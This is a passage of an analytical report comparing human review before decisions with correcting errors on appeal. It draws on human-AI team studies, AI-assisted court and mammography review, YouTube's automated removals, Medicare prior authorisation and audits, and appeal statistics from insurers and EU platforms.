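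The participants were members of the public with no stake in the outcome. The AI gave no reasons for its ratings and never deferred a case. The experiments are better evidence about anchoring than about the accuracy of trained officials.

### What hundreds of experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

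The outcome depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI did better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers in the sample used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

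This is weaker evidence against human review than it looks, because it mostly concerns a different design. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain. The comparison of whether people or the AI performed better also covers whole tasks, not just the cases that a machine would defer.

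More capable AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, but they may also have differed in other ways.

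AI agents did this second analysis, including searching for papers and extracting numbers. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so individual figures may contain errors. The main result is more credible because it agrees with the earlier analysis, which people compiled from almost entirely different studies.

### Default judgments in debt cases

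When a debt collector sues and the debtor doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, which lets the collector recover the money without a contested hearing. In Los Angeles, debtors respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court can't count on them to point out mistakes. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

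In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses a language model to search the filings, assess whether each requirement is met and quote the passages that support its answer. To get reliable answers for comparison, the researchers had three trained law students check each case independently and treated the majority view as correct. Of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have lowered the amount.

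For the experiment, Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 other law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave them up to ten minutes per case. They compared 204 reviews by students who had the assistant with 204 by students who did not.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
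| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% (not significant) |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% (not significant) |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

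On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%. For the five requirements where the time saving was significant, it ranged from 24% to 34%. Accuracy improved most where students had to search many pages for a single fact, with 47% to 62% fewer errors.

The table also shows what the person adds to the machine, which many such studies leave out. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right 88.4% of the time, the assistant alone 92.7% and the two together 93.7%. Most of the improvement over students alone therefore came from the assistant. The additional point from the students was not statistically significant, though they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On the last requirement in the table, the two together did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

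Serious errors were too rare for precise estimates. In 11 of the 204 reviews, the court should have refused the case outright. Students alone rejected eight of these, and students with the assistant rejected nine. The difference was larger for the 18 reviews in which the court should have reduced the amount. Students alone noticed 11 of these, and students with the assistant noticed 17.

The time saved may matter as much as the accuracy. If a whole review became 25.9% shorter, an office that handles 90 cases a day could handle about 121. If 100 cases arrived every day, its backlog would stop growing.

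In the experiment, a person reviewed every case and the assistant gave an opinion on all of them, so it doesn't test deferral. If a system decided the clear cases automatically, reviewers would be left with the cases on which its advice was least reliable. The result also depends on the quotations, which let reviewers check the assistant's answer against the filing, whereas participants in Agudo's experiments saw only a rating. Court staff have more experience than the students but much less time per case, so the gains in practice could be larger or smaller.

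### Breast screening with one reader or two

The largest trial of AI-guided review, MASAI, took place in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Lund University explains that AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to this procedure and 52,872 to standard double reading.

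*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. That works out at 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% fewer, which is consistent with the 44.2% reduction in workload reported in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Detection still rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, without a significant increase in false alarms.

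The number of cancers found doesn't show how many the readers missed, so *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports the trial's latest results, counts interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear scan and before the next screening. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women (HealthDay, 2026). The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was not worse by more than a preset margin, and it succeeded. It was too small to establish that the procedure was better on this measure, as the lead author acknowledges in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), so the 12% difference may be due to chance.

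Of the detected and interval cancers combined, AI-supported screening found about 80% and standard reading about 74%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the gain as significant and reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI has an advantage over the laboratory studies because its radiologists were screening real patients, so the results already include any anchoring, fatigue or loss of effort. It could also measure errors that nobody challenged, because a missed cancer often becomes apparent within a year or two, whereas a wrongful refusal of rent support produces no comparable evidence.

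But a radiologist still read every scan, so MASAI doesn't test a machine that clears the easy cases by itself. It shows only that a second reader can be unnecessary for most scans. It also can't separate the effect of allocating readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas. In a Korean study in the same review, a single radiologist found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. This suggests that assistance with reading matters on its own, although the study was not randomised.

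Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09). These results support letting AI handle more of the routine work, but they are averages over all scans, so they don't show whether radiologists do better than AI on the scans that are hard for it.

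### Reviewing beforehand or on appeal

None of these experiments compares reviewers who make the initial decision with reviewers who hear appeals, but they offer some evidence on how the two tasks differ.

An official reviewing an appeal knows what the machine decided, because the appellant is disputing it. If only people with wrong decisions appeal, the decision the official sees is always wrong. In Bondi's experiment, seeing a wrong prediction lowered reviewers' accuracy by 8.7 points. If 4% of people with correct decisions also appeal, as in one version of the 10,000-case example, about a third of appeals concern errors. On Bondi's figures, the help from seeing correct decisions would then roughly cancel out the harm from seeing wrong ones. However, Bondi's participants had no reason to suspect any particular prediction, whereas an official reviewing an appeal has been warned that the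 decision may be wrong. Officials may also hesitate to overturn a decision already in force, for example because they would have to justify the reversal to a colleague, but none of these studies measures that.

However, the appellant can add documents or say which payment the machine misread. The default-judgment experiment suggests that such help is valuable, since students made far fewer errors when the assistant directed them to the relevant passage. The benefit could be smaller in appeals, because appellants have an interest in the outcome and may point only to passages that support their case.

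Reversal rates from real appeals can't establish how accurately officials review hard cases, because people choose whether to appeal and the file often changes between the decision and the appeal. A direct test would give officials the same claims in four randomly assigned versions: with or without a decision already in force, and with or without the claimant's objection and documents. Some of the decisions would have to be correct, so that researchers could also count how often officials overturn them.

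## What happened when one design replaced the other: YouTube and Medicare

Organisations that switch designs provide a rougher but more realistic test than an experiment. In 2020 YouTube largely stopped checking flagged videos before removing them and relied on appeals to correct mistakes. Medicare made the opposite change in 2014, when it began requiring advance approval for a type of ambulance ride whose cost it had previously tried to recover through lawsuits.

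### YouTube without its reviewers

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged videos that might break the rules and sent them to human reviewers, who decided whether to remove them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. If the software had removed everything it flagged, it would have wrongly removed all of these videos.

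When reviewers had to stay at home, YouTube let its software remove many videos without human review, knowing that some of them broke no rule. It could have limited enforcement to what the remaining staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in these areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

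TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the numbers of removals and appeals. The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter after the shift.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per removal | 3.0% | 2.9% |
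| Reinstatements per appeal | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements per removal | 0.7% | 1.4% |

If the staff who heard the appeals decided them correctly, the 161,000 removals that YouTube reversed in the second quarter were wrong, so the error rate was at least 1.4%. If uploaders whose videos broke no rule were also at least as likely to appeal as those whose videos broke one, the error rate among all removals was no higher than the 50% among appealed ones. At most 5.7 million removals were then wrong. The same reasoning gives an error rate of 0.7% to 25% for the first quarter. The two ranges overlap, so these figures alone don't prove that accuracy fell, although YouTube expected it to.

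If wronged uploaders appeal more readily than others, a rise in wrong removals should have pushed the appeal rate up. The rate stayed near 3% because unsuccessful appeals fell from 2.2% of removals to 1.4%. They may have fallen because many removals no longer brought a penalty.

YouTube normally issues strikes to accounts that break its rules, and it can close a channel after repeated strikes. During this period it issued no strike for a video that nobody had reviewed, unless it had very high confidence in the violation. Software could therefore take down a video, which YouTube can put back, but it could rarely start a process that might close a channel. This is close to the guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested, which requires human approval only when an action is hard to undo. Uploaders who received no strike also had less to gain from an appeal. Some whose videos were wrongly removed may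 not have appealed, in which case reinstatements understate how much errors increased.

YouTube expected more appeals and assigned extra resources to them. Appeals almost doubled, and a team sized for the old volume would probably have built up a backlog. The company's post doesn't include waiting times, so it doesn't show how long the 161,000 reinstated videos were offline. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 42% of removed videos had no views and another 24% had ten or fewer. For videos that broke the rules, this means the software mostly acted before they did much harm. But videos removed by mistake, even those with no views, might have found an audience later if they had stayed up.

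YouTube did not present automated removal as a permanent replacement for human review. As reviewers came back to work, it planned to send them to the areas where they would have the most impact, which is again a form of selective review. YouTube also needs reviewers' decisions to train its software. Appeals are a poor substitute because they produce labels only for removed videos whose uploaders object, and not for harmful videos that the software missed.

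### Why the YouTube figures are not a clean test

YouTube took people out of many decisions and, at the same time, lowered the level of suspicion at which it removed a video. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in a quarter, and it's unlikely that reviewers had previously been checking and approving all of the additional videos.

YouTube's lower threshold probably made the additional removals more doubtful on average, so errors would have increased somewhat even with every reviewer at work. As a rough calculation, suppose that under the old rules YouTube would have removed 5.6 million videos in the second quarter and reinstated about 41,000 of them, as in the first. The other 5.8 million removals would then account for about 120,000 reinstatements, or 2.1%, nearly three times the original rate.

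The figures also count only videos that YouTube took down and put back, not harmful videos that stayed up. The option that YouTube rejected would have meant fewer wrong removals and more harmful videos online, so a comparison needs counts of both errors. No group of videos stayed under the old system in the same months for comparison. The pandemic may have changed what people uploaded and how much time they had to appeal, and the extra appeal staff may have been more willing to reinstate videos than earlier staff were.

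The fourfold rise in reinstatements came from a combination of fewer reviewers, broader removals, fewer strikes and a better-staffed appeals process, so it can't be attributed to removing human review alone.

### Paying first and chasing the money later

Medicare uses software to check all claims and pays most of them without anyone reading the medical records. People review less than 1% of claims, according to *Medicare* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

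Officials use the term "pay and chase" for paying claims first and recovering the money later if a payment turns out to be wrong. CMS (2016), the agency that runs Medicare, acknowledged in testimony to Congress that it had historically depended on this method, and described its efforts to keep fraudsters out in advance. The typical error is an overpayment, which the recipient has no reason to report, so correction depends on auditors, whistleblowers and prosecutors instead of appeals.

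Medicare covers people with kidney failure, many of whom go to a clinic three times a week for dialysis, which filters their blood. It pays for an ambulance only if the patient can't travel safely any other way. Some companies used ambulances to carry patients who could have gone by car, and prosecutors accused some of these companies of paying patients to ride. The number of ambulance rides to dialysis more than tripled between 2003 and 2014, while the number of patients grew by only 54%.

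*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compares lawsuits against these companies with a rule that required approval in advance. The data cover 37.5 million rides between 2003 and 2017, for which Medicare paid $7.7 billion, or about $205 a ride.

### Lawsuits against approval in advance

The government introduced the two remedies, court cases and prior authorisation, in different places at different times. Prosecutors and whistleblowers brought 43 criminal and 26 civil cases across 26 federal court districts. In December 2014 Medicare began to require prior authorisation in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. Before a patient's fourth ride in 30 days, a company had to prove that the patient needed an ambulance, and then renew the approval periodically. Medicare extended the requirement to five more states and Washington, DC, in January 2016.

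Eliason and colleagues use this staggered timing. They measure how payments in a district changed after it came under the new rule, then subtract the change over the same months in districts that had not. The difference is the effect of the rule if all districts would otherwise have followed the same trend. They use the same method to estimate the effects of the first criminal case and the first civil case in a district.

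In the 2022 draft of the paper, Eliason and colleagues estimate that prior authorisation lowered the natural logarithm of payments by 1.129 over two years. In percentage terms the reduction is

$$1-e^{-1.129} = 0.677,$$

or about 68%. The same conversion gives the other figures in the table.

| Change in the district | Payments | Rides |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | −68% | −60% |
| First criminal case | −19% | −24% |
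| First civil case | no significant effect | no significant effect |

The fall under prior authorisation was immediate and lasted. The effect of criminal cases built up gradually, and after two years it was only a fifth to a quarter as large as that of prior authorisation on the logarithmic scale. Additional cases in the same district still left it far smaller. The 19% estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and so is the effect of prior authorisation when the researchers measure it in dollars instead of logarithms.

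Part of the reduction came from refusals. Reviewers approved only 35% of requests in the first year and between 57% and 66% in later years. Many companies also stopped requesting approval. The number of companies offering these rides fell by 24%. The share of claims that Medicare refused after the ride jumped above 20% and then declined.

Lawsuits did little because few companies faced one and those that did often kept the money. More than 3,000 companies provided such rides in the last six years of the data, but prosecutors charged only about 100 companies and individuals. In northern Indiana, the one district that gave the researchers complete records, courts had ordered defendants to pay $5.1 million since 2016 and the government had recovered $123,496, or 2.4%. On these figures, a company that took money by fraud had about a 3% chance of prosecution. Even if courts ordered every prosecuted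 company to repay three times what it took, the government could expect to collect only about 25 cents for every $100 taken by fraud. The government had also seized $1.97 million from one defendant, but that money was still in litigation after seven years. Counting it as recovered would raise the 25 cents to about $4. Criminal cases probably worked better than civil ones because dissolving a company can avoid a fine but doesn't keep its owner out of prison.

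Prior authorisation removed the need to recover payments afterwards. Medicare's chief actuary estimated that a national programme would cost $38.1 million in the first year and $28.6 million in each later year. Eliason and colleagues estimate that each lawsuit costs at least $250,000, so suing nearly 3,000 companies could cost up to 20 times as much as a year of prior authorisation. *Ambulance Taxis*, the researchers' own summary of their published article for Microeconomic Insights, estimates that requiring prior authorisation nationally from 2003 would have saved $4.8 billion.

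### Did patients lose rides that they needed?

The researchers also checked whether the rule behind the 68% saving had harmed patients. Across about 15 million patient-months, they found no significant worsening in dialysis sessions, deaths, hospital admissions for any reason, or admissions for excess fluid, which often indicates too little dialysis. They also found no significant harm among patients who had taken at least 100 ambulance rides before the rule.

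Most patients whose ambulance company closed as the rule began evidently had another way to get to dialysis. Only 10% switched to another ambulance company, while 85% continued dialysis without an ambulance. When companies had closed before the rule, 65% of their patients switched to another. The share who went without treatment the following month was 1.5% for closures as the rule began and 1.9% for the earlier ones.

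Patients who still rode in ambulances after the rule took effect were sicker than earlier riders, as one would expect if reviewers mostly refused people who didn't need an ambulance. The typical rider also used ambulances for three months instead of six.

The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on attendance. The estimates rule out a fall of 0.6% or more in dialysis sessions, and the standard errors in the draft imply that admissions rose by at most about 1%. By the same calculation, monthly deaths could have risen by up to about 15% in the whole sample and 25% among frequent riders. The best estimates are close to zero, and a large rise in deaths without more missed sessions or admissions would be hard to explain. Still, the study can't exclude harm to a small group of patients, and it did not measure what patients spent on other transport or how hard it was to arrange.

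The ambulance rule also differs from selective prior review because it covers all repeated rides of one type, including those that any reviewer would approve at once. A model that sent only doubtful patients to review might have saved as much with less paperwork, but it might also have missed companies that knew how to make patients sound eligible. The study compares early review with late enforcement, and both relied on people, so it can't show whether people or machines make better decisions.

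The study's alternative, litigation, was also an especially weak form of after-the-fact correction. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and in criminal cases prosecutors must prove fraud beyond a reasonable doubt. Some prosecutors collected video of supposedly bedridden patients walking. An auditor who can reclaim a payment directly has a much easier task.

### Audits of hospital stays after payment

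Medicare has such auditors, four private firms called recovery auditors. From 2011 it directed them to look for hospital stays it had paid for but patients had not needed. In most audits, an algorithm flagged a claim and a nurse or medical coder then read the patient's records. In 2011, 57% of these reviews found no error, 37% found an overpayment and 6% an underpayment. The firms kept 9% to 12.5% of what they reclaimed. At the programme's peak they audited 4% of all hospital admissions.

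Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, finds that every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. She compares hospitals on opposite sides of a border between two auditors' regions, because hospitals with more unnecessary stays may attract more audits, which would distort a simple comparison of heavily and lightly audited hospitals. For example, one hospital in Oklahoma had an audit rate of 1.44%, while hospitals within 100 miles of it in Kansas averaged 5.42%. She also predicts each hospital's audit rate from the rates at other hospitals in its state, to exclude differences in the hospitals' own conduct.

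In the 2023 version of the paper, Shi reports that an additional percentage point in the 2011 audit rate reduced admissions by 1.9% by 2012. Stays of up to two days, which Medicare most suspected of being unnecessary, fell by 4.6%, while longer stays hardly changed. Admissions at the two groups of hospitals had followed similar paths before 2011, so the result is unlikely to be a coincidence. Averaged over 2011 to 2015, however, the reduction in admissions was 1.5% and not statistically significant.

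Her savings figure depends mainly on admissions that never took place. For each additional percentage point of auditing, Medicare paid auditors about $88,000 per hospital by 2015. It kept $232,000 in reclaimed payments and avoided about $1.85 million in new ones:

$$\frac{232{,}000 + 1{,}850{,}000}{88{,}000} \approx 24.$$

Deterrence accounted for 89% of the savings. Without it, the return would have been about $2.60 per dollar. The higher figure of $29 per dollar assumes that Medicare kept all of the $721,000 that auditors demanded. Under that assumption, deterrence accounts for 72% of the savings.

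The difference between $232,000 and $721,000 comes from appeals. So many hospitals disputed the auditors' findings that they helped create a large backlog of appeals. In 2014, Medicare offered to pay 68% of the disputed amount to any hospital that dropped its appeals over short stays. For the lower estimate, Shi assumes that hospitals got back 68% of everything the auditors had reclaimed. Correcting errors later can lose most of its direct savings if many of the people affected appeal and the appeal staff can't keep up.

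Hospitals also spent $178 to $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. This spending rose sharply in 2011 and then fell back, which suggests that most of it went on one-off changes. Some hospitals bought software that checks a patient's record against the insurer's rules and tells doctors, before they admit the patient, whether the stay is likely to count as necessary.

Shi looked for harm to patients using a 2013 rule that protected a stay from these audits if the patient's time in hospital included two midnights. Someone who arrived at an emergency department at half past midnight was less likely to reach the second midnight than someone who arrived an hour earlier, and so was more likely to face an audit. In Florida, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight, and kept these patients under observation instead of sending them home. For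 patients in the middle of the severity range, admissions fell by about a quarter. Patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in that group. This is reassuring, but return visits are an incomplete measure of health, and the hospital discharge data don't record deaths after patients leave.

### The accountability office's comparison

GAO compared review before payment with review after payment more directly, because Medicare's contractors read similar records in both. The regional contractors that process claims did about 3 million reviews in 2013 and 2014, 98% of them before payment. They chose claims at high risk of error, so their work is Medicare's closest equivalent to selective prior review. The recovery auditors did about 2 million reviews, 85% of them after payment.

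GAO concluded that reviewing claims before payment protects public money better than reviewing them afterward, for two reasons. Medicare classified as uncollectible 6% to 9% of the overpayments that contractors found each year from 2007 to 2010. Collecting the rest takes work, such as tracking debts and managing repayment plans, that Medicare avoids when it refuses a claim before paying it. Officials from Medicare and its contractors told GAO that the reviews themselves work much the same way before and after payment.

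For hospitals and other providers, the main difference was who held the money during a dispute. After a postpayment review, a provider can keep the payment through the first two levels of appeal. If Medicare denies a claim before payment, the provider has to wait for its money and receives no interest if it wins. Providers also valued being able to discuss a finding with a recovery auditor before appealing, and some had gotten findings reversed this way. Medicare offered no such discussion before payment because contractors had only 30 days to decide.

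GAO could not show that review before payment gave better value than review after payment. It found that recovery auditors cost $158 per review and identified $14 in improper payments for each dollar of fees. Another contractor, which worked only after payment, cost $256 per review and identified $7 per dollar. Medicare had no reliable figures for the contractors that worked mostly before payment, because some had not reported what they spent on reviews and they calculated savings in different ways. Two counted the amount the provider billed, which one contractor estimated at three to four times what Medicare allows.

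The $14 isn't all money that Medicare kept either, because it includes findings that hospitals later overturned. That helps explain why it is well above the roughly $8 per dollar that Medicare reclaimed in Shi's more favourable scenario.

Payment by results also influenced what recovery auditors reviewed. Hospital stays made up 87% of their postpayment reviews in 2013, although they accounted for less than a third of improper payments. Claims for medical equipment had an improper payment rate of 66% but made up only 3% of the reviews. Auditors identified an average of $3,085 in improper payments per hospital stay reviewed, compared with $308 per doctor's claim. They therefore had a financial reason to focus on hospital stays, but this left most errors in other kinds of claims unreviewed.

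By law, Medicare must pay recovery auditors out of the money they recover, so the auditors can't normally review claims before payment. A trial in 11 states lifted this restriction from 2012 to 2014, and Medicare officials considered it a success. GAO recommended asking Congress to let the auditors review claims before payment permanently. The health department disagreed, pointing out that other contractors already did such reviews. GAO reported no results from the trial that would allow a comparison of errors or costs.

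### Why these results are compatible

Lawsuits hardly reduced ambulance fraud, while audits of hospitals returned $24 for every dollar spent, partly because a hospital can't easily close down and keep the money. It expects to bill Medicare for decades and handles so many admissions that an audit rate of 4% makes repeated audits almost certain. An ambulance company could operate for years without being prosecuted, and could disappear if it was. Many unnecessary hospital stays were also honest misjudgements, which a hospital can reduce with better software. Software wouldn't solve the problem at a company whose business depends on passengers who don't need an ambulance.

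The hospital audits also worked largely by leading hospitals to review stays in advance. Hospitals that feared losing payments began to check stays before admitting patients. They did this at their own expense and knew things about the patients that Medicare didn't. Admissions stayed lower even after Medicare scaled the audits back in 2014, perhaps because hospitals kept the new software. Such a lasting change is plausible only when whoever makes the errors can learn from the corrections.

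Savings per dollar also shouldn't decide which method is better, because a cheap method that catches a few large errors can have an excellent ratio and still leave most of the waste in place. If prior authorisation for ambulance rides had cost what the actuary estimated in each of the 15 years from 2003 to 2017, the total would have been about $440 million. It saved $4.8 billion, or roughly $11 per dollar, which is less than half of Shi's figure. The true ratio is probably higher, because the cost estimate also covers other repeated ambulance journeys. Yet prior authorisation removed about two-thirds of spending on the rides, whereas one more percentage point of auditing removed about 2% of hospital admissions.

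GAO's argument is also compatible with Shi's result. Recovering a wrong payment costs more than refusing it, and some of the money is never recovered, even if the threat of recovery also deters hospitals. Review before payment may deter them as well. To compare the methods fully, Medicare would have to measure deterrence under both, but in 2016 it lacked reliable figures even for the claims its main prepayment reviewers had refused.

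The Medicare studies and the YouTube figures also concern opposite errors. Medicare was trying to stop payments it shouldn't make, while YouTube removed videos that should have stayed up. An agency that decides rent claims makes both kinds of error, and a savings figure like Medicare's would not show wrongful refusals like the one the woman with the back pay received.

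## What appeal records and random audits reveal about uncorrected errors

Appeal records include a wrongful refusal only if someone challenged it. Suppose 80 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and all 80 of those people appeal, along with 20 who were correctly refused. If officials decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 80% of the refusals appealed, although only 8% of all refusals were wrong. If instead 500 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong, but only 10 of those people appeal, along with 90 who were correctly refused, officials reverse 10% of the refusals appealed, although 50% of all refusals were wrong.

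In Medicare's own insurance, 63.9% of appeals over medical equipment succeeded in 2022, compared with 26.3% of appeals under the ambulance rule, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation. But people appealed only 1.5% of equipment denials, compared with 19.6% of ambulance denials. Medicare therefore reversed about 1% of all equipment denials and about 5% of all ambulance denials, even though equipment appeals succeeded more often.

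### Medicare Advantage in 2024

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare's own insurance and cover about 33 million people. Nearly all their members need prior authorisation for some expensive services, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reviewed on appeal. About 9.3% of all denials were therefore overturned at least in part (0.115 × 0.807).

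Nobody appealed the other 88.5%, about 3.6 million denials. Let u be the share of these that were wrong. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, the error rate among all denials was

$$0.093 + 0.885\,u.$$

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong (u) | Wrong denials | Error rate among all denials | Share of wrong denials that people appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 million | 9.3% | 100% |
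| 10% | 0.7 million | 18% | 51% |
| 50% | 2.2 million | 54% | 17% |
| 80.7% | 3.3 million | 80.7% | 11.5% |
| 100% | 4.0 million | 98% | 9.5% |

Every row fits the published figures, but the range narrows under the plausible assumption that people with a wrong denial are at least as likely to appeal as people with a correct one. In that case, the error rate was no higher than the reversal rate, 80.7%. The same reasoning gave an upper limit of 50% for the error rate of YouTube's removals. The assumption may not hold if the patients insurers most often wrongly deny are too ill to appeal.

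The last column matters for choosing between the two designs because, in the 10,000-case example, correcting errors later was cheaper than prior review only if more than about 34% of wronged people appealed. Medicare Advantage would exceed that share only if fewer than about 20% of its unappealed denials were wrong, which the appeal records can't show.

The lower end of the range isn't certain either. KFF notes that insurers may reverse a denial because the first request lacked the documents to justify the treatment. Such a denial may have been correct given the documents the insurer had, although the patient still had to wait for care that was eventually approved. If half the reversals had this cause, the minimum error rate would be 4.6%. Insurers may also have rejected some appeals that deserved to succeed. The records contain almost nothing about mistakes among the 48.7 million requests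 that insurers approved in full, because patients don't appeal approvals.

Appeal results differ widely between insurers. At Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, people appealed 1.6% of denials and 51% of those appeals succeeded, so the insurer reversed 0.8% of its denials. The share of its denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99%, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. At Centene, 95.5% of appeals succeeded. Centene may have denied more requests wrongly, received more incomplete requests, or been more willing to reverse its decisions.

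### Newer figures from insurers

A federal rule required insurers to publish more figures for 2025, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analyses those from the largest insurers. In Medicare Advantage, 67% of appeals against denials of non-urgent requests succeeded. The rate was 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, which mainly cover people with low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. The 67% doesn't show that the Medicare Advantage rate fell from 80.7% the year before, because it covers only six insurers, leaves out urgent requests and weights each insurer by its membership.

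The gap between the three markets may have more to do with the appeals process than with the original denials. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, a step that isn't automatic in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review leads Medicare Advantage insurers to check appeals more carefully. A higher reversal rate may therefore mean that insurers are better at correcting their errors.

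The median response time for an ordinary request was about one day in all three markets, which suggests that review before treatment doesn't have to be slow. But a median doesn't measure the longest waits, and in a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults reported that in the past two years their insurer had delayed care they needed. The one-day figure also covers only the first decision, and insurers don't have to publish how long appeals take or how many they received.

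The 2024 and 2025 figures both combine denials by machines with denials by people, so they can't show whether software makes more mistakes than staff or whether people are more likely to appeal its denials. Some insurers use AI to review requests, and KFF thinks that technology partly explains the fast responses.

Polls give only weak evidence about why so few people appeal. Nearly 70% of insured adults told KFF that prior authorisation is a burden, and a quarter had difficulty understanding terms their insurer uses. This fits the idea that appeals take too much effort and that people can't recognise errors, but the questions were about insurance in general. It would be more useful to ask people with a recent denial whether they thought it was wrong, whether they knew they could appeal, and whether they got the treatment some other way. The last question matters because someone whose doctor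 sent in a new request has less reason to appeal than someone who gave up.

### Online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge moderation decisions with the platform and then with an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in about two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. The announcement doesn't include the total number of decisions, which is needed to calculate even a minimum error rate for that period.

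Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' official figures for the second half of 2025. Of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, 39.1% led platforms to reverse their decision at least in part. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

Platforms must also send each decision to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which recorded 3.8 billion decisions in the 180 days to early September 2026, 43% of them fully automated. Most of the 3.8 billion have little to do with speech. Maynard notes that Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of all entries, nearly all of them product listings it removed.

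The reported share of automated decisions is also unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million database entries from eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but reported making them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, found that platforms had automated the vast majority of an earlier sample of 439 million decisions.

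TikTok sent 169 million decisions to the database in the second half of 2025. Users challenged 15.4 million decisions, and TikTok reversed 46.2% of those, or about 7.1 million. This puts the error rate roughly between 4.2%, if all of the approximately 154 million unchallenged decisions were correct, and 95%, if they were all wrong. TikTok's own report counts 259 million actions for the same six months, which would lower the minimum to 2.8%.

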